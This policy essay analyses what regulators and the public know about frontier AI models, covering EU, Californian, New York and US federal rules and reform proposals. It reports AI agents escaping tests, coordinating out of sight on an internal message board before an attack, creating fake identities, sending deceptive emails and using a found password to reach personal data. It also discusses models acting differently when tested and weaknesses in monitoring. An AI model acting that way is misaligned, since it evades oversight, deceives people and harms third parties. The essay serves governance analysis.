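The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025. A company that offers such a model must write technical documentation and share part of it with businesses that build products on the model. Under the transparency chapter of the Act's Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), the company also gives documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The public gets a summary of the training content.

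The Act sets stricter duties for the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons or by escaping human control. According to the European Commission, a company must notify the Commission when it learns that it is developing such a model. Companies can meet most of the other duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the relevant companies have signed. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, companies following the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

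On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), so after four such quarters its fine could reach about $2 billion.

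The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date seems more likely, since his firm represents AI companies in Europe and 29 August was a Saturday. The Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Even these summaries, which are meant for the public, were therefore missing in many cases a year after the duty to publish them began.

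In early November the Office was still analysing the largest companies' replies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, this time about models that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

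Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. To that extent the Commission was no worse informed than the developers, and a reporting duty can't supply information that the developers lack. The cases the Commission found in the press are harder to excuse. Virkkunen did not say whether the companies had decided those cases were not serious enough to report or had reported them late.

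The Commission argues that the rules are working because they have already forced companies to provide information. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say what the information was, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The public therefore has to trust the Commission's claim, much as it has to trust METR's account of what Anthropic redacted.

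The AI Office needs staff to read what companies send. It has about 125 people, who also deal with chatbots, deepfakes and large online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the research group Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

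The Office also depends on other governments. After the American export order of June 2026, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. For part of that time, before August, the Commission could not yet demand access, so a future wait might be shorter. But the Commission's powers over companies don't override an American order that forbids a company to share its model with foreigners.

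### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish some information and report other information in confidence. They must publish a framework on their websites explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. They must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.

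Under SB 53, companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state may pass these reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The law also protects employees who work on the gravest risks if they report concerns. Large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company and update them every month on its response.

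New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will also have to register with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. RAISE has no protections for whistleblowers. The table compares the duties under the three laws.

| Law | What the government receives | What the public receives | Deadline for reporting incidents |
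|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Notice that a company is developing one of the most advanced models, a safety report before it goes on the market, and other documents on request | A summary of the training content | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for severe damage to critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each released frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
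| RAISE Act | Registration, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each released frontier model | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

In April 2026, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* listed California and New York as the only American jurisdictions with enforceable duties on frontier developers. Neither state can stop a release or require particular safeguards. The EU can do both, but neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much a company must reduce a risk, so even a regulator with full information may have trouble showing that a company has done too little.

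It is hard to tell what SB 53 has achieved so far. Companies should have filed several quarterly summaries by now, but outsiders can't read them. The state can't easily judge them either, because it doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify what companies report. METR could tell that Anthropic's public risk report in August was understated only because it had also read the private version. A state official with only a short summary would probably have missed this.

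Three months is also a long time at the current pace of development. Anthropic's scores on its own index have recently risen by about 7 points a quarter, more than the average lead of its internal models over its public ones. If a company started using a stronger model the day after filing a summary, California might not learn of it until the model was nearly out of date.

### A model that never leaves the company

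Laws designed for products tend to miss a model that never becomes one. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which looked at the rules as they stood in January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps:

1. It is unclear when internal use counts as something the law covers.
2. Companies assess a model at fixed moments, but an internal model can change every day.
3. Regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do.

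To see how these work together, suppose a company with offices in California, New York and Ireland finishes a model in January 2027, gives it to its researchers and never offers it to anyone else.

California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. The company must review its risk assessments before using the model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines that word. The company could argue that 200 researchers using the model all day are still testing it.

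European law is less clear. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers the model, because putting an AI system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use, and the law treats a company's model as on the market once the company builds it into such a system. They consider the exemption for scientific research too narrow to cover commercial work on the next model. But the Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

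The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, don't settle the matter, because a company and the Commission could each rely on a different part of Recital 97. The recital, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts companies from the duties for models they use only in internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and don't affect anyone's rights. But it also states that the most advanced models should always be subject to the relevant duties.

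Politicians have argued over the same point since agents began escaping from tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, warned in autumn 2026 that the rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce them from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. That would let the Commission act after an accident, but it might not learn about a model that stays under control during testing.

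In February the company trains its model on the company's own code and lets the model start training runs. In March it connects the model to other AI agents. By April the model can do much more than the version the company assessed in January. Under the state laws, the company uses its own criteria to decide whether the model has changed enough to require a new disclosure, and it could regard each step as minor. The EU asks companies to update their reports after a material change, but the company again makes the first judgement about what is material.

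By then, California and New York would each have a summary written by the company. New York would also have the company's registration, which wouldn't identify the model. The AI Office would have the company's general safety framework, because the Code requires the detailed model report only when a company puts a model on the market. If the company accepted that the Act requires notification even for a model it never meant to sell, it would also have told the Commission that the model existed. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators can't use their power to demand documents until they know what to ask for, and this notification could solve that problem in Europe.

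An accident would change this, since all three laws require reports of serious incidents, and EU signatories must report them even for unreleased models. But the reports come after the harm. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began with an unreleased model in early May. Agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and the notes grew into a message board where the agents shared parts of attacks and divided up the work. A regulator told only about the break-in would have missed about two months of warning signs.

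Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and can see live monitoring data. A regulator with that kind of access could have seen the message board, but it would also have needed staff who recognised it as a danger.

### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government imposes no duties like those of the states or the EU. Instead, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites companies to let officials examine powerful models early. According to *Under the Radar*, an analysis by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, the government can test a model for up to 30 days before the company plans to give it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others, develop classified tests to determine which models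 can hack well enough to count as "covered".

The government spent two months writing the detailed framework and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. Nolan's sources say it covers closed models that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a "national-security risk", and that neither term has a clear definition. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

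Secret test questions are defensible, as they are for some of the developers' own tests, but that doesn't explain why the public can't know the rules about who must be told, who gets early access to the models and what happens if a model does badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually argues for less regulation, called the process a licensing regime negotiated behind closed doors. Smaller companies and open-model developers fear that customers will prefer models with the government's approval, and they can't find out how to get that approval.

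In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that both technology companies and policy groups were worried about the government's lack of openness, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. Outsiders therefore now face two gaps, since they don't know what the companies know or what the government has learned from them.

The America First Policy Institute objects that the order leaves out models that companies don't plan to release, which it calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". The 30 days run up to a planned release, so they never begin for a model without one. The institute estimated that in early 2026 such models were about two months ahead of the public frontier, close to the lead Brinton's calculation implies for Anthropic. It also cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. The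 export order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it would have barred Anthropic's foreign employees from those two models but not from the successor.

Safe Superintelligence, an extreme case, has never released a model, and according to the institute the government cannot see what the company is building.

The order may not be quite as weak as this suggests. It lets companies and officials decide together whether a model still "under development" is covered, though the institute couldn't tell whether this includes access to the model or at what stage. The 30 days also come before trusted partners get a model, so the review can start well before the public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April 2026. If the order had been in force, the government could have started testing on 8 March, a week or two after Anthropic's staff got the model and three months before the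 public got Fable 5.

In practice the gap would probably be longer. Nolan reports that officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The framework also reportedly limits how a company's own employees can use a submitted model during the review. This would be a rare restriction on internal use, but it gives a company another reason to finish its internal work before submitting the model, or not to submit it.

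The institute wants officials to see unreleased models, and it says little about telling anyone else.

### The government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models by agreement with the companies and depend on their goodwill for access to anything the public can't use, such as the non-public classifiers the institutes found ways to bypass. But they can publish some of their findings, so the public gains more from their work than it has so far from the confidential reports under SB 53.

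In July 2026 the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks, with access to the internet and with key safeguards switched off. It reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and that it did not fully understand why the models had acted against real targets.

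These tests took place after both companies had offered the models to at least some customers. They show what a public body can find when a company removes the safeguards for it. An ordinary customer could not have run the same tests. They also show that government testers can lose control of a model, as the companies did. The institute said it was building new network controls and live monitoring.

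### What Anthropic told its investors

Securities law exists to protect investors, but anyone can read a public company's prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator. The public version came out on 26 October, almost five months later. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), it contained about 94 pages of risk factors, with more risk disclosures than the draft Reuters had seen.

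Some of this was information companies usually keep private. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash in hand at $131 billion. The commitments show outsiders how fast Anthropic expects to grow, but not how much computing power any model took to train. thezvi also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic had told the public a good deal about this work, but in a prospectus it had to say what would happen to the business if the work failed.

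The filing also described four models that reached outside computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. A testing contractor had left them connected to the internet by mistake. One early model, unable to solve a task, found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and viewed an individual's personal data. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) had noted in September that Anthropic had reported incidents like these, so probably only the details were new, and Hindustan Times is at best partly right to call the incidents previously undisclosed.

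A prospectus has to cover what matters to investors, which isn't always what matters for safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but thezvi thought the filing played the danger down and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. A warning can protect the company from lawsuits if the risk later comes true, so lawyers have a reason to list every danger, however unlikely, and it is hard to tell from the list which ones worry Anthropic's staff.

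The prospectus was more specific about training. In October, it had already disclosed the pretraining delay that Amodei announced on 30 November as evidence of the company's caution. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic warned investors that such safeguards could slow its progress against competitors and hurt its revenue.

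The two accounts are consistent, but neither is detailed enough to check. The prospectus gave a minimum length, more than a month, and no dates. Amodei, as quoted by Tech Trenches, gave a minimum of six weeks and named the months the delay began and ended, November and January, but not the days. The delay could therefore have lasted anywhere from six weeks (late November to early January) to thirteen (November 1 to January 31).

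Accountants check the financial statements in a prospectus, but nobody outside the company has to audit its training schedule. Even if the legal risk kept Anthropic honest about the delay, the company might have started late anyway, for instance because its new chips or data weren't ready, and given the safety reason because it was also true. To tell, an outsider would need the original dated plan and the records of when the computers were ready. The SEC could demand such records in an investigation, but it would need a reason to suspect that the company had misled investors, and a delay for security is unlikely to provide one.

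## Whether the gap is built in or a result of policy

Outsiders can lack knowledge because it is expensive to acquire or because somebody decided not to share it. To find out what a company learned from a frontier training run, an outsider has to pay for a similar run or rely on what the company reports, and no law would make the run cheaper. But if a contract lets a company redact an evaluator's report, the two sides could quickly agree to change it. How far legislation could narrow the gap depends on which cause matters more.

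### The case that the gap is built in

Frontier developers learn mainly by experiment, and few outsiders can afford experiments on the same scale. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter to investors from the fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimated that more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments or the company's own use of Claude. It also estimated that Anthropic's staff account for roughly a third of all use of Claude in the world, up from less than 10 per cent in the first half of the year. If these estimates are roughly accurate, Anthropic uses most of its computing power to produce knowledge for itself rather than to serve customers. Outsiders also learn less from reading about an experiment than the developer learns from running it, because the developer can change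 one thing and run it again to find out why it worked.

Outsiders could not buy everything developers know, because much of it is skill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), called this kind of knowledge tacit and observed that we can know more than we can tell. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none got one working from published papers alone. Those that succeeded had learned from people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls and staff who changed jobs.

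The evidence that AI training works the same way is indirect. Companies compete hard to hire each other's researchers, who can't legally bring documents with them. METR depended on two Anthropic researchers to interpret the company's data. Rost borrows a distinction from Collins and Robert Evans between the expertise needed to do a kind of work and the expertise needed to discuss it competently with people who do it. Regulators usually have only the second kind, and Rost thinks it starts to fall short with the strongest AI systems.

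Tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt that longer documents will close the gap, but other measures still might. The laboratories Collins studied learned the skill once they could talk to people who had it. The terms on which evaluators can talk to a company's staff therefore matter, and the company sets them. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are much stricter on this point than Anthropic's for METR.

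The third structural argument is that AI widens any lead once it speeds up research. Suppose two companies would each gain 15 capability points a year without AI. One speeds up its research by 60 per cent with an internal model, about the effect METR's central figures imply for Anthropic. The other gets a 30 per cent speed-up from the best model it can buy. The first now gains 24 points a year and the second 19.5, so the gap between them grows by 4.5 points in a year even if their researchers are equally good.

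The result depends on the second company having worse AI, which is partly a matter of policy. In its system card for Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, for example with pretraining pipelines or chip design. Its stated reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, also quoted by Willison, objected that the frontier would keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew. He argued that a company that has the best model and wants the industry to slow down should stop its own staff from using that model, but he would rather open this kind of research to as many people as possible.

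Anthropic's restriction also affects what outsiders can measure. An academic who tests how well Fable 5 can do AI research is testing a model that Anthropic has deliberately weakened at that task.

Finally, disclosure can be dangerous. In their paper on internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues accept that details of a company's monitoring could help attackers, or a misaligned model, avoid it. They distinguish such safeguards from alignment practices, the methods a company uses to shape a model's behaviour. Publishing alignment practices generally does not reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so the danger justifies secrecy about only part of a company's safety work.

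If building a frontier model takes skill that can't be learned from documents, companies have a weaker case for withholding documents as dangerous, because a novice could do little with them. The documents would still help a rival, whose researchers already have the skill. Public disclosure may therefore help other frontier companies more than the academics and officials it was meant to inform, which is a reason to send some details to evaluators or regulators instead.

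### Rost's argument about disclosure

Rost goes further and argues that some ignorance would survive full disclosure. He distinguishes six kinds of opacity:

| Kind of opacity | Where it comes from | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds something that outsiders could understand | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have more material than they can get through | Partly |
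| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn a law's broad aims into technical rules | Partly |
| Epistemic | The field has nothing that inspectors can physically count or measure | No |
| Adversarial | The system notices that someone is testing it and changes its behaviour | No |
| Self-referential | The company writes the rules, runs the tests and interprets the results | No |

He illustrates epistemic opacity by comparing AI testing with nuclear inspection. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being better physicists than the people they inspect. An AI test, however, can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

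Adversarial opacity is the most serious obstacle for AI, but it affects developers as well as outsiders, so it doesn't widen the knowledge gap between them. Developers' remaining advantage is their record of how the model behaves in everyday work. A company could show that record to evaluators, who would then know nearly as much as the company, though both might still know too little.

Self-referential opacity exists because governments left companies to supervise themselves, and it has little to do with the technology. A law could give that supervision to someone else. Rost thinks better institutions could fix most of the failures he found. He also points out that a regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works, so a government can act even if it can't close the gap.

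His evidence for a general trend is weak, as he acknowledges. He rated five existing arrangements on six criteria and counted how many criteria each one strained or failed. Sentencing software got 3, the American regulator of AI medical devices 1, the EU AI Act 3, the UK's AI Security Institute 4, and companies' voluntary commitments 6. The scores rise roughly with the power of the AI, but the pattern almost disappears without the voluntary commitments. The medical regulator also has the lowest score, although its devices are more complex than sentencing software. Weak institutions could explain the pattern as well as powerful models, since the medical regulator has had legal powers for over a century and the voluntary commitments date only from 2023.

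### The case that the gap is a matter of policy

The cost and difficulty of frontier development do not alone determine what outsiders know. Disclosure did not fall steadily as models became more expensive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Changes in the index's criteria explain much of the fall, but they do not explain companies' growing reluctance to take part. Companies in the same market also score very differently.

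Access for evaluators gives cleaner evidence, because in October 2026 Anthropic worked with the same evaluator, METR, under two sets of terms. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's study of its research speed, but could make redactions only in narrow categories under its agreement for METR's embedded evaluators. Anthropic's models, its rivals and the sensitivity of its data were the same under both agreements, so the difference came from Anthropic's decision to accept different terms.

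Competition limits how much a company can choose to disclose. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, blames intellectual property for the companies' failure to give evaluators the full access they promised, since even a well-meaning company with no misconduct to conceal wants to protect it. A company that discloses alone gives its rivals information and gets none in return. If a law required every frontier developer to disclose, each would lose some secrets but learn some of the others'.

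Karpf (2026) argues more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation changes the direction by rewarding some uses and punishing others. On this view, today's secrecy is the expected result of a few lightly regulated companies competing for customers and investors. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself, and notes that Amodei, who is proposing the rules, runs the company that is winning the race.

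### What each argument explains

The gap in knowledge of what models can do is mostly the result of policy. Anthropic, and then the US government, decided when the public could use a Mythos-class model. The built-in part of the gap comes from the cost of thorough testing, which leaves academics with weaker results even for commercially available models. Public funding for testing could reduce this part, but the companies' budgets would still be far larger.

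The argument that the gap is built in is strongest for knowledge of how companies make their models, because that knowledge consists largely of costly experiments and the skill to interpret them. Even so, many of the facts could be stated briefly. IBM published its computing costs, and OpenAI published years of pretraining scores in a single essay. A law could require a company to state how much computing power it used and whether it filtered dangerous material out of its training data, but it could not give a university the judgement that a team gains from training ten models.

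The gap in knowledge of a model's behaviour and safeguards is partly built in and partly a result of policy. The details of a filter that blocks questions about pathogens should not be public, and some faults are unknown even to the developer. But outsiders can learn a lot when a company gives them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how, with Anthropic's permission, one skilled outsider, David Rein of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of its system for monitoring its own agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about.

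Outsiders know least about internal deployment, and the structural argument explains the gap least well there. Most of the missing facts, such as the number of employees with access to a model, are ordinary workplace facts. Outsiders wouldn't need rare skills to understand them, and companies could report them without expensive experiments, unless they haven't kept track of what their own agents are doing. Companies have some reason to keep these facts from rivals, but that reason hardly applies to a confidential report to a regulator.

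The widest part of the gap may be the easiest to narrow by law, but waiting would make that harder as AI speeds up research. Anthropic makes a similar point in *When AI builds itself*. It describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and says that full recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Why a bank is an imperfect model

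Supporters of embedded evaluators often compare them to bank examiners. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites banking as a precedent for placing independent reviewers among a company's staff. The comparison is useful because banks also have trade secrets, complicated products and customers who can't judge the risks themselves, and none of this has kept examiners out.

The first problem with comparing embedded evaluators to bank examiners is that the evaluators have less power. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a bank regulation specialist and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, on the difference. Examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or replace its managers, and in extreme cases the authorities can close it. Embedded evaluators can investigate and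 report, but they can't stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks that if a company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their findings, they resemble an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up without government help.

Outside evaluators can have some effect without a veto over release. Albert Ziegler leads AI work at XBOW, a security company that has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI. He says his team has no veto, but by recording a risk the developer missed, it can force the developer to make an informed decision before release. He adds that testing a model with prompts can reveal a dangerous ability, but judging the whole system may require access to its instructions, permissions, security controls and records of what it tried to do.

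Bank examiners also have better measures of risk. They can compare a bank's capital with its possible losses, using rules that apply to every large bank. AI has no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a model, unlike a loan portfolio, may behave better when it is being examined.

The embedded evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can. American examiners' reports on individual banks are confidential, so supervision narrows the knowledge gap between banks and their regulators but leaves the public relying on the regulators. METR, by contrast, can publish its conclusions about Anthropic. An AI regulator modelled closely on bank supervision might therefore have the power that METR lacks but tell the public less.

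Hill doesn't consider bank supervision a complete success either. Supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and critics have often accused them of growing too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, which favours large companies over small competitors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at the frontier, which would spare small companies but not a newcomer trying to catch up.

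### Releasing a model before using it for research

Two proposals target the release lag. Jacob Brinton, who calculated Anthropic's average internal lead, wants companies to use only released models for internal research. Patel would add a delay, barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He hopes this would alert governments and the public to what AI can do, prevent the leading company from gaining extreme power, make the race less intense, and give developers time to correct a model's faults.

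Mythos is an example of how much difference these rules would make. The table gives the earliest date in 2026 on which Anthropic could have used Mythos to build stronger models, if the first two waiting periods had started when most staff got the model and Fable 5's release date had stayed the same.

| Rule | Earliest use for building a successor |
|---|---|
| No rule | Late February |
| Anthropic's present trial, 14 days | Mid-March |
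| Amodei's proposal for a law, 60 to 90 days | Late April to late May |
| Brinton's rule, after public release | 9 June |
| Patel's rule, 90 days after public release | 7 September |

Either rule would have given Anthropic a strong reason to release Fable 5 earlier. This is the main attraction of both, since a company that wanted to keep improving its models would have to let outsiders use them. Under Patel's rule, the public would get a model three months before the company could use it to help build the next one.

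Both rules would close much of the capability gap and some of the gap in knowledge about how models behave, because thousands of users find faults that a company's testers miss. They would reveal little about how a company trains its models or supervises its agents. They would also need precise definitions, because a company could otherwise price a model so high that few people bought it, or claim to comply with a product in which users can't tell what the model is doing. Under Patel's rule, the law would have to say whether the time limit is paused when a government takes a model offline, as happened to Fable 5. Both rules would also need inspectors to find out which models a company's researchers were using.

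The strongest objection to release is that it gives people who want to do harm access to dangerous models. The staff who spoke to Mills worried that their companies could no longer prevent it. A determined user can try one prompt after another until the model helps with a biological weapon, and monitoring may not detect this.

Patel replies that such a model is even less fit to build its successor. He compares the company to someone who decides a dog is too dangerous for the park and leaves it at home with a baby. If monitors can't catch a model helping a terrorist, he argues, they can't be trusted to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. His rule would let a company keep a dangerous model off the market as long as the company also kept it out of research on its successor. Companies could take time to build safeguards first, and Patel would even let them train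 public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use them for it.

The reply is persuasive about models that act against their developers' wishes, but less so about misuse. A model that always obeys its users could be fairly safe with vetted employees and very dangerous with a terrorist. A company might learn to supervise agents in a data centre before it can block clever requests from millions of strangers. Patel's rule would then stop research for a reason that has little to do with the risks of that research. If a released model refused to do AI research, outsiders would also be unable to test the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement, as is the case with Fable 5 today.

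AdamYedidia was largely convinced by the essay but doubts its claim that a period of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. The two settings are very different, and a model that behaves well for customers writing emails has had little chance to sabotage a training run.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants waiting periods too, but without the requirement to release. The table lists his five principles for legislation, as reported in Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

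| Principle | What the law would require | Who would learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and disclosure of serious incidents | Auditors, and the public about incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by an agency or licensed third party, with power for the authorities to block training, internal use or release | The testers and the authorities |
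| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's at every frontier company | The evaluators, and the public as far as they can publish |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, except for safety work | Mostly the developer |
| Pacing | Power to stop models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety | The agency that sets and checks the thresholds |

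The first two principles would cover the unreleased models that current American rules largely miss, and the second would provide the power that Hill finds embedded evaluators lack. The thresholds are the least developed part. Amodei suggests that a body such as CAISI could set them but proposes no values.

The 90-day waiting period is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model, and they need it. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. But the researchers would be Anthropic's own, so the company would learn much more about the model while outsiders without access learned nothing new. The wait would narrow the knowledge gap only if evaluators or government testers also studied the model during that time.

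thezvi supports most of the principles but doubts that they would have much force as written. He can't see how to specify a risk assessment that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't game if it wanted to. His evidence comes from Anthropic, which wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside the safety policy it actually follows. Nathan Calvin, whose criticism he relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complained that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

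Calvin also criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thought it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei has since written in an essay that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. It will be easier to judge whether Anthropic lobbies for that position or for something closer to the draft when Congress has a bill to vote on.

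Others reject the approach altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. If companies obeyed the ban, it would limit the gap by stopping them from building the strongest internal models, but the government would need to know a great deal about companies' work to enforce it.

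### Disclosures about internal deployment

The proposal from Charnock and colleagues in April 2026 is more modest and aims at the part of the gap where the structural argument is weakest. They list disclosures about what internal models can do, how staff use them, which safety measures apply and who governs their use. They would start with four questions, which they think would cost companies little to answer:

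1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it finds them?
2. How far do its internal models differ in ability from its public ones?
3. What safety measures apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, such as one that invalidated their published argument that their internal use was safe. The public would get a summary, and evaluators and regulators would get the details.

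If these rules had applied in early 2026, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos when its staff began to use it, more than three months before the public could. The summary would have given outsiders an idea of how strong the model was, but no way to test it. It would also have described how Anthropic's agents were supervised, which neither Patel's rule nor Brinton's would reveal.

The main weakness is that outsiders can't verify the answers. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this but think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration of its research is a reason to be less confident, since a company can leave readers with the wrong impression without lying.

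Mandatory disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for faults in their own governance, because they would have to publish what they find. A company might point to a rival's weaker rules as proof that its own are good enough, or treat the required list as the most it should ever disclose. Confidential reports would reduce the first problem but tell the public less.

Embedded evaluators could check many of the answers against company records. An evaluator with access to the logs could, for instance, calculate the share of training changes that an expert reviewed. They could also read a sample of the reviews to see whether the experts had examined the changes or merely approved them.
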